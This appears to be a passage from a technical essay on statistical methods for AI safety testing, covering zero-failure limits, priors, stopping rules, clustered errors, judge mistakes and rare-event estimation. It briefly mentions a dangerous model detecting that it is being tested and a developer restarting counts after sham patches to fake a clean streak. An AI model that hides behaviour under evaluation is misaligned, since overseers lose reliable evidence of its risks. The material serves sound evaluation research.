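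A first failure may change these intervals less than testers expect. *First time seeing a rare event* gives an interval of about 0 to 3/n before the failure and about 0.1/n to 4.7/n after it. For 1,000 runs, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 0.47%. The change in the lower limit matters more, because the behaviour is now known to be possible.

### Choosing a prior when the test finds nothing

When a test finds no cases, a Bayesian result can depend heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted.

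A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* reactions in *a* + *b* patients. Statisticians use both the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues also built an informative prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | 95% upper limit after 0 of 167 |
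|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 reaction in 2 patients | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 1 | 1.1% |
| Informative | 0.042 in 28 | 0.11% |

Supposedly neutral priors give different limits, and shrinking a in a Beta(a, a) prior can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should base the prior on what they know. They also object that any symmetric prior implies a 50% chance that more than half of patients will react, which nobody believes.

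Their own prior shows how hard this is to do well. Its average and 95% point look sensible, but it puts about half its weight on rates below two in a billion. That weight near zero, more than the 167 patients, explains why the final limit is so low. A developer who built a prior for a new model from its predecessor's failure rate could make the same mistake without noticing, and would also be assuming that the two models behave alike. It is safer to report the rule-of-three limit alongside any result that relies on an informative prior.

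Using an upper limit can also lead to too little caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate. For a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, that limit implies a probability of under 2% that she was ill, whereas Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate implies 5.3%. Likewise, a developer who uses the upper limit for a monitor's false-alarm rate will underestimate the probability that each alarm is real.

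### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur approaches clean results by asking how much they should change someone's mind. The *evidential ceiling* of a test is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed budget. One hypothesis is that the model's harmful rate is elevated, p₁, and the other is that it is acceptable, p₀. A clean result in n independent trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

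[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

which is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means that the result is worthless as evidence.

If all 520 prompts get clean answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 for p₁ = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%. Someone who gave elevated risk a 50% probability before the test should still give it 44% afterwards. With p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%.

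| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The column to use depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, the regulator should approve it only after those odds have fallen a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, which is feasible, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%, which usually is not. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger prompt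 sets.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in 520 prompts. The two move the odds by equal factors in opposite directions when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate the single failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is. When the elevated rate is above about 0.27%, both results favour the acceptable rate, the clean one more strongly. For example, elevated and acceptable rates of 1% and 0.5% would produce, on average, 5.2 and 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the acceptable rate.

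One reproduced example is nearly enough to show that a model can produce a particular dangerous output, but a test that finds none doesn't show that it can't.

### Discrimination and the choice of hypotheses

How differently dangerous and acceptable models respond to a test matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to one ninth (0.1/0.9) of what they were. With a fixed prompt set that draws bad answers from dangerous models 0.1% of the time and from acceptable ones 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much.

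A high success rate does not by itself make a failed attack strong evidence. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack multiplies the odds by only 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failed campaigns by this team would be weaker evidence than one by the more discriminating team. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. A developer could estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish this figure. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

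The formula assumes independent trials, which is easy to violate. On a perfectly repeatable system, 520 runs with one seed count as a single trial, so the ratio is 0.9995 instead of 0.77. Prompts written from the same template tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. And as with the misaligned coding assistant earlier, a clean result is uninformative if a dangerous model can detect the test.

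Kaur's figures also depend on the other assumption, that only two rates are possible. With an elevated rate of 0.1% and 520 clean trials, the ratio is 0.77 if the acceptable rate is 0.05%, but 0.95 if it is 0.09% and 0.59 if it is zero. A clean test therefore looks weak partly because it is being used to distinguish a rate from half that rate. Halving the odds of a 1% rate takes 138 clean runs if the alternative is 0.5%, but only 69 if the alternative is practically zero.

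The true rate may also be neither of the two. Suppose a tester considers 1%, 0.5% and 0.01% equally likely, then sees 520 clean runs. The probabilities of these rates become about 0.5%, 7% and 92%. A tester who considered only the first two rates would have concluded that 0.5% was almost certainly right. Testers can avoid this by spreading belief over the whole range of rates, but the result then depends on the prior again. Kaur's ratio is most useful for planning, when a tester can compute it for several pairs of rates and see whether the proposed test could change anyone's mind.

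### When to stop

All of these calculations assume the number of runs is fixed in advance. Testers often watch the results come in and stop when they have seen enough, and the usual formulas can then give wrong results.

Stopping at the first failure is fine for showing that a behaviour exists, but it inflates the estimated rate. If the first failure comes on run N, the natural estimate is 1/N. When the true rate is p, the average of that estimate is

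p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If a tester stops at the first failure and reports 1/N, where N is the total number of runs, the estimate averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%, and 0.69% when it is 0.1%, almost seven times too high. Early failures cause this bias, because a failure on the second run gives an estimate of 50%. A tester who wants a rate can instead continue until a planned number of failures, k, and report (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is unbiased for any k of at least two. This method also suits the precision target above, because a tester can aim for 100 failures without knowing the rate beforehand.

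Stopping when the results look good is more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants 299 clean runs in a row to claim a rate below 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of passing on one attempt is 5%. But if the developer responds to each failure by applying a patch that does nothing and restarting the count, a streak of 299 will eventually occur, after about 1,900 runs on average, and the final report would look the same as an honest one.

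Statisticians have developed *anytime-valid* tests, which keep their guarantee whenever the tester stops. One can think of them as bets against a hypothesis. To test whether the rate is 1% or more, a tester starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 0.995/0.99 after each clean run, and halves it after each failure. If the rate really is 1%, the average change per run is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

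so the game is fair, and at higher rates it is a losing one. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as the total reaches $20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this kind of rule to evaluate language models, with a threshold of one divided by the permitted error rate.

With no failures, the total reaches $20 after 595 runs, about twice the 299 of the fixed plan. In return, the test can continue after a failure. The tester loses half the money and needs 138 more clean runs to win it back. This matches the 138 in Kaur's table because the bet multiplies the money by the inverse of Kaur's ratio. A bolder tester could bet on a rate of zero and reach $20 after 299 clean runs, but would lose everything at the first failure. Restarting with a fresh dollar after a failure would break the guarantee, unless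 the model has changed and the tester treats each version as a separate test.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to repeated answers to one prompt. The procedure keeps a confidence interval that is valid at every step and stops once the whole interval is above or below a permitted rate. It builds the interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not take into account that the variance is low when an event is rare, so even without repeated checking, a Hoeffding limit needs about 15,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

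In a Bayesian analysis, by contrast, one failure in 100 runs gives the same updated distribution whether the tester planned 100 runs or planned to stop at the first failure and saw it on run 100. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on this principle to support stopping as soon as an estimate is precise enough. The principle doesn't justify discarding earlier runs, as the developer with the useless patches did. The resulting estimates are also accurate only on average over models whose failure rates follow the prior, so a uniform prior offers little protection against error when the rate is very low.

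Interval width is a poor guide to when to stop testing if the tester uses the normal interval, which has zero width after the first clean run. With a Wilson interval, the tester would need 381 clean runs to reach a width of one percentage point.

*Knowing When to Stop* adds that test items should be in random order and that changes in the model during the test can invalidate the decision to stop. Testers using a commercial service can guard against such changes by recording the model version with every run and spreading each scenario's runs over the whole test period.

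## Dividing runs between scenarios and repeats, and allowing for judge errors

With a budget of 1,000 runs, a tester could run 1,000 scenarios once each, 100 scenarios ten times each, or ten scenarios 100 times each. These plans use about the same computing, but they can differ greatly in how precisely they estimate the average rate, because running one scenario ten times teaches the tester a lot about that scenario but little about the others.

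### Two sources of variance

Suppose a tester draws S scenarios at random from a larger population and runs each one m times. The measured average rate can be off because the draw included unusually many risky scenarios, or because the sampler produced unusually many failures on the scenarios drawn. The two effects add up:

variance of the average rate = B/S + W/(S × m)

B is the between-scenario variance, which measures how much the per-scenario rates differ. W is the within-scenario variance, the mean of p(1 − p) over the scenarios, where p is each scenario's rate. Extra repeats shrink only the second term.

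The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the between-scenario share of the total, B/(B + W). It is 0 when every scenario has the same rate, and 1 when every scenario either always fails or never does. A tester who treats all S × m runs as independent will calculate a variance of (B + W)/(S × m). The true variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = (m × B + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

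For 100 scenarios with ten repeats each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 182 independent runs (1,000/5.5).

| Plan (ρ = 0.5) | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error if the average rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios × 1 run | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.5 | 667 | 1.2 points |
| 100 × 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 2.2 points |
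| 10 × 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 6.7 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, 100 scenarios would be worth only 100/ρ, or 200, independent runs.

Repeats lose less of their value when a behaviour is rare in every scenario. If no scenario has a rate above 1%, ρ cannot exceed 0.01, so ten repeats per scenario give a design effect of at most 1.09. With 1,000 repeats per scenario, the design effect could still reach 11.

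The B/S term applies only if the tester wants to generalise to new scenarios. A developer checking a patch against a fixed set of 100 scenarios may care only about the average over that set, and the variance is then W/(S × m). In the 100 × 10 plan, the standard error is then 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for generalising to new scenarios. Treating the runs as independent gives 0.95, which is wrong for both purposes.

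Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times under each of two prompts. Pooling the runs gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, because on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. These figures come from one benchmark at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make repeats more useful.

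Lowering the temperature to reduce the noise is not a good alternative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the per-scenario rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Greedy decoding turns every rate into 0 or 1. W falls to 0 but B triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeats can no longer reduce any of it.

### More scenarios or more repeats

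When the total number of runs is fixed, W/(S × m) is the same however the tester divides them, while B/S falls as S grows. The best plan for estimating an average rate is therefore to use as many scenarios as possible, with one run each.

This assumes that new scenarios cost nothing. If writing and checking a scenario costs c times as much as one run, the best number of repeats per scenario is √(c × W/B), according to the formula Zhou and colleagues use. At ρ = 0.5, W equals B, so if a scenario costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of repeats is five.

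Running each scenario only once has a serious drawback in safety testing, because the results cannot distinguish a mild risk in every scenario from certain failure in some, as with models A and B earlier. When m is 1, the variance is (B + W)/S, and B and W cannot be estimated separately from the results.

A second run on the scenarios that failed is a cheap way to tell the two kinds of risk apart. If the average rate is r, the chance that a scenario that failed once will fail again is

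r + ρ(1 − r)

With an average failure rate of 1%, this is 1% if every scenario has the same rate, 50.5% if ρ = 0.5, and 100% if each scenario either always fails or never fails.

Finding all the risky scenarios takes more repeats. If a model fails a scenario in 10% of runs, three runs will show no failures 73% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) took three answers per prompt at temperature 0 and found no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models. If a model fails a scenario in 20% of runs, ten runs will show at least one failure 89% of the time.

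A tester can save runs by choosing which prompts to repeat. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep an updated probability distribution for each prompt's rate. They choose the next prompt by how much one more result from it should reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen rate. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43 to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly. It offered little advantage on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o mini treated nearly all of them the same way.

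The runs used to find the worst scenario should not also be used to estimate its reported failure rate. If 100 scenarios all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets ten runs, there is a 72% chance that at least one scenario fails four or more times, giving it a measured rate of at least 40%. Estimating the rate from fresh runs of that scenario would avoid this exaggeration.

### Intraclass correlation in agent tests

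Mustahsan and colleagues estimated intraclass correlations for agents on two benchmarks, with 64 trials per question. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which has three levels of questions that need reasoning and tools, and 50 from FRAMES, which has questions that combine facts from several documents.

| Questions | GPT-4o with web search | GPT-5 with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (easiest) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
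| GAIA Level 2 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 (hardest) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 0.735 | 0.496 |

GPT-4o made 64 attempts at each of the 53 Level 1 questions, 3,392 in all, and got 22.7% right, with a 95% interval of about ±8.7 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the interval would have been ±1.4 points. At these values the design effect is about 36, so the attempts gave about as much precision as 93 independent ones.

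Mustahsan and colleagues advise 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates kept falling up to those numbers of trials. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. Much of this fall probably comes from their formula, which estimates B from the spread of the questions' observed averages without subtracting the W/m that chance adds. On Level 1 with two trials, this omission alone would raise GPT-4o's value from about 0.56 to 0.64, close to the 0.648 they report.

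Zhou and colleagues do subtract it, and they needed fewer runs. Estimates from two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 for all five runs. For a safety test, two or three repeats may therefore be enough to estimate ρ when failures are common. When failures are rare, the estimate will depend on the few scenarios that fail at all.

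A model can have a low intraclass correlation without being erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues classify values below 0.5 as poor reliability, but they note that tasks of similar difficulty can also produce low values. A model that fails every scenario 1% of the time has a correlation of zero, yet it passes 99% of its runs.

### Clustered standard errors

A tester can allow for related runs without estimating ρ. Miller brought *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences, to language model evaluations. In slightly simplified form, the formula is

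standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

where n is the number of runs and a cluster is a group of related results, such as all runs on one scenario. A run's deviation is its result (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) minus the average rate.

Suppose that ten of 100 scenarios fail all ten of their runs and the other 90 never fail. The average failure rate is 10%, or one failure per ten runs. Each failing scenario deviates from the average by 10 − 1 = 9 failures, and each clean one by 0 − 1 = −1. The squared deviations add up to 10 × 81 + 90 × 1 = 900. Dividing the square root, 30, by the 1,000 runs gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, about three times what independent runs would give. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the tester can get the same result by averaging each scenario's runs and calculating an ordinary standard error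 from the 100 averages.

Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites the threefold increase for repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage.

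If a developer wrote several scenarios from one template, the tester should treat them as one cluster. When the clusters are less obvious, software can look for them. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by similarity of meaning and report 4 to 73% lower average error on tests of resistance to attacks.

Two models are best compared on the same scenarios. The tester subtracts one model's rate from the other's on each scenario and calculates the standard error from those differences. If the two sets of scenario averages are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with using separate scenarios. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which uses 200 prompts with eight responses from each model, explains that a bootstrap keeps this advantage only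 if it resamples all the models' responses to a prompt together.

Like the normal interval for one scenario, the clustered standard error shrinks to zero if no run fails.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model treats the per-scenario rates as draws from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the individual rates. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, which can include further levels such as subject areas or AI models. In their GAIA data, with about ten runs per task, agents mostly succeeded on every attempt at a task or on none. For such data they recommend a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution.

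In the simplest version, the per-scenario failure rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, with mean a/(a + b) and intraclass correlation ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For an average failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. This model predicts that 74% of scenarios will pass all ten runs, compared with 35% if every scenario had a 10% failure rate. After k failures in ten runs, the estimated failure rate for a scenario is (a + k)/(a + b + 10).

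| Failures in ten runs | Raw rate | Estimate if ρ = 0.5 | Estimate if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 28.2% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 91.8% | 41.0% |

The model moves each scenario's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when scenarios tend to be alike. This *partial pooling* makes estimates from a few runs more stable, but it can hide a dangerous exception. A scenario that failed ten times out of ten deserves attention whatever the other scenarios did, so testers should publish the raw counts as well.

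The beta-binomial also shows how much the upper limit from a test without failures depends on ρ. If 100 scenarios each pass all ten runs, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate is 0.3% when ρ is 0, about 1.0% when ρ is 0.5, and 3% when ρ is 1. The limit also depends on how failure rates are distributed across scenarios. If a few scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail, ρ is again about 0.5, but the limit is 1.5%. A test without failures provides no estimate of ρ, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs and report 3%.

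Later work supports modelling the extra variation. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a beta-binomial model fitted results from a mathematics contest and an agent benchmark much better than a model without the extra variation. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects performance were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the bootstrap estimates.

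In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This advice is unsafe because one interval may contain the other only because the model with the wider interval has had so little testing. With a uniform prior, a model with no failures in ten runs has a 95% interval of 0 to 24%, which contains the interval of about 3.8 to 6.5% for a model with 50 failures in 1,000 runs.

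### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, a failure has meant a run the judge flagged. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs it flags.

Suppose 0.1% of runs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged runs are harmful.

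If the tester knows both accuracy figures, the error can be reversed. The observed rate is p × s + (1 − p) × f, where p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (1.089% − 1%)/0.89, or 0.1%.

The correction works reasonably well for common behaviour. Ma and colleagues compared their judge with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 agent trajectories. The judge passed 32 of the 44 the experts considered successful and 2 of the 56 they considered failures. Its errors therefore lower the benchmark's scores. Applying the formula to the best agent's success rate of 48.8% gives about 65%, if the judge was as accurate for that agent as for the sample.

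When the true rate is near zero, the correction is unstable because it subtracts two almost equal numbers. If the tester puts the judge's false-alarm rate at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected rate roughly doubles, from 0.10% to 0.21%. If the tester puts it at 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 answers known to be harmless. Even if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, a test of 10,000 runs would give a negative estimate nearly one time in five. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the result only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

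A tester who knows only limits on the judge's errors can report a range for the true rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives such bounds. If the judge's sensitivity is at least 90% and its false-alarm rate is at most 1%, an observed rate of 1.09% is compatible with any true rate from 0.09% to 1.2%.

For rare behaviour, it is better to have people review every flag and a random sample of the remaining runs. The estimated number of harmful runs is then

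confirmed flags + unflagged runs × share of the sample found harmful

In 10,000 runs, the judge above would flag about 109 runs, about nine of them harmful, and would miss about one harmful run. Reviewing the 109 flagged runs removes the false alarms if the reviewers are right. Reviewing a sample of the unflagged runs limits how many harmful runs the judge could have missed, but the sample has to be large. If 500 unflagged runs all prove harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harmful runs among the unflagged ones, or about 59 missed runs. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about ten.

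Statistical software can correct for a judge's errors by combining its scores with a smaller set of human labels. The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels. That minimum is far too low for rare harm. If 0.1% of runs are harmful, 15 randomly chosen runs have only a 1.5% chance of including a harmful one.

### Random and consistent judge errors

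Some judge errors change when the judge scores the same run again. When Ma and colleagues scored fixed trajectories three times, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6. Repeating the whole test, including the agents' runs, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. A full repeat includes the judge's variation, yet the Kimi figure was lower than with rescoring alone, so three repetitions are too few to separate the judge's variation from the agents'.

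A variation of 0.8 to 0.95 points matters little for success rates near 42%, but the same variation would be much larger than a harmful rate of 0.1%. The variation may differ at such a low rate, since judges tend to vary most on borderline cases. It also depends on which model's answers the judge is scoring. In Larsen's check on identical answers, the judge was less consistent on Qwen 2.5 7B than on Llama 3.1 8B.

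Scoring each run several times and averaging reduces this random variation, but not the errors that a judge makes every time, which can be much larger. When Ma and colleagues replaced their Claude judge with a Qwen judge, one agent's success rate rose from 34.9% to 47.3%. Larsen's two judges labelled 5.6% and 8.3% of the same 35,005 answers as compliant. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which used simulated ratings of language learners' answers, repeated ratings from the same model and prompt agreed closely, while disagreement between models about particular answers was the largest source of error.

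Random judge errors add to W and make a model look less consistent than it is. If a judge always misreads one scenario, the error adds to B instead, and the model appears to fail that scenario every time. More runs with the same judge would seem to confirm the failure, so a person should read some of the flagged runs before anyone tries to fix the model.

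## Estimating probabilities too small to count directly

Measuring a rate of one in a million by counting takes about 100 million runs, which few testers can do. Engineers and financial analysts faced the same problem long before language models, and they developed two main solutions. One makes the rare event common, then corrects the estimate for that change. The other breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps. Researchers have recently adapted both to language models.

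### Importance sampling

For a fixed scenario, let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge flags y and 0 if it doesn't. The per-scenario rate is then

rate = Σ P(y) × h(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now take a second model, called the *proposal*, that produces y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

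rate = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

Because this is an average over the proposal's outputs, a tester can estimate it by drawing n outputs from the proposal, giving each flagged output the weight P(y)/Q(y) and every other output zero, and dividing the total by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every flagged output that the original can.

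To compute a weight, the tester scores the same text with both models and, for each model, multiplies together the token probabilities. P(y) must reflect the temperature and other sampler settings for which the tester wants to estimate the rate.

Suppose a judge flags 0.1% of a model's answers to some request as harmful, with 0.02% being direct instructions and 0.08% being instructions hidden in a story. A proposal distribution produces direct instructions 10% of the time and stories 40% of the time. If all answers of one kind have the same weight, the weight is 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002 for direct instructions and 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002 for stories. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the proposal are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 500, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Direct counting would need about 500,000 answers for the same precision.

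The ideal proposal would produce only flagged outputs, in the same proportions as the original model:

Q(y) = P(y) × h(y) / rate

Every weight would then equal the rate itself, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the rate, but it is a useful target. A good proposal makes harmful outputs common while preserving their relative frequencies, as the one above does by keeping four stories for every direct answer.

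### How a wrong estimate can look precise

Now suppose the proposal gives direct instructions 50% of the time and stories only 0.01% of the time. A direct answer has a weight of 0.0004, and a story has a weight of 8. There is a 95% chance that 500 samples include no stories. In that case, the tester sees about 250 harmful answers with identical weights and reports a rate of 0.02%, which is a fifth of the true rate, again with a standard error of about 4.5% of the reported value.

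When a story does appear, it adds 8/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 1.6%, sixteen times the true value. These occasional large overestimates bring the long-run average up to 0.1%, so the method is unbiased even though nearly every estimate is badly wrong. If the proposal could never produce a story, the average would be wrong too.

A common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, measures how evenly the weights are spread. In this example it would usually look perfect, because every observed harmful answer has the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that observed weights cannot rule out failures that the sample missed. A better check is to run the original model 10,000 times. The tester would expect two failures if the estimate of 0.02% were right, but would see about ten.

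Long answers are more likely to have large weights, because an answer's weight is a product over its tokens. The weight of a 100-token answer is about 132 if each token is 5% more probable under the original model than under the proposal, and about 0.006 if each is 5% less probable.

### Using a modified model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues used a modified version of each tested model as the proposal, one that gave harmful answers more often. To keep it close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities at each token and could let the original model finish the answer after a set number of tokens. Tokens that the original model generates don't change the weight, because P and Q are equal for them.

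A stronger modification produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less. To balance the two, Angell and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*. They generated answers under many randomly chosen settings, kept the harmful ones, and weighted them to represent the original model. They then chose the setting that made those weighted answers most probable, which is the closest available match to the ideal proposal. They chose it using a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and applied it to all of them.

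With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. The method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Its advantage over counting was largest where the behaviour was rarest. Angell and colleagues also tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each, and it worked for both.

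These comparisons leave out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so they provide little evidence about rates well below one in 10,000. Direct counting is a poor reference even at that rate, because 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time.

The method can still return much smaller numbers. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, too small to check by direct counting. Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For the most harmful rewording of that request, the estimate was 0.15%. Rewording often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a per-scenario rate may apply only to one exact wording. For the most harmful rewordings, the estimates agreed with counts from 200 ordinary samples.

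### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* uses the fact that a small probability can be a product of larger ones. If an output must pass through several levels on the way to failure, then

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model's answer runs past 4,000 tokens. One answer in ten passes 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those passes 2,000, one in ten of those passes 3,000, and one in ten of those passes 4,000. The rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

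The tester starts 1,000 answers and stops each at 1,000 tokens, when about 100 are still unfinished. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, continues each copy with new random draws to the next length limit, and repeats the process for four limits in all. Multiplying the shares still unfinished at each limit gives the estimated probability that an answer runs past the last one. If all the copies behaved independently, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate after 4,000 partial answers. Direct counting would need about 280,000 complete answers for the same precision. The real error is larger because copies of the same beginning tend to develop alike.

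*Sequential Monte Carlo* is the general name for methods that extend many partial samples together, copying some and dropping others. The copying usually depends on a score of how close each partial sample is to the event. In the length example the score is obvious, but for deception or sabotage someone has to devise one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that needs no proposal, because the original model writes every token. At set points in the text, the method sorts partial answers into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and adjusts the copies' weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful.

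The earlier example with two openings shows why this helps. There, 2% of answers open with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", but the "Sure" answers account for about nine tenths of the harmful ones. An ordinary sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 20 that open with "Sure". If the tester knows the 2% share, they can instead continue 500 copies of each opening, giving the "Sure" copies a total weight of 0.02 and the "Sorry" copies 0.98. The expected estimate is still 1.1%, but its standard error is 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary sample.

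Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however one groups the partial answers, but poor groupings make it imprecise. Their best versions group partial answers first by the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and later by the judge's score for the unfinished answer.

They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The two best versions, with 14,336 samples per estimate, averaged 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. Single estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. By their calculation, these versions were about twice as efficient as direct counting, while Angell and colleagues' method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as counting on this prompt. Direct counting with 14,336 samples would also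 give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time, compared with about 3% for the most efficient weighted ensemble.

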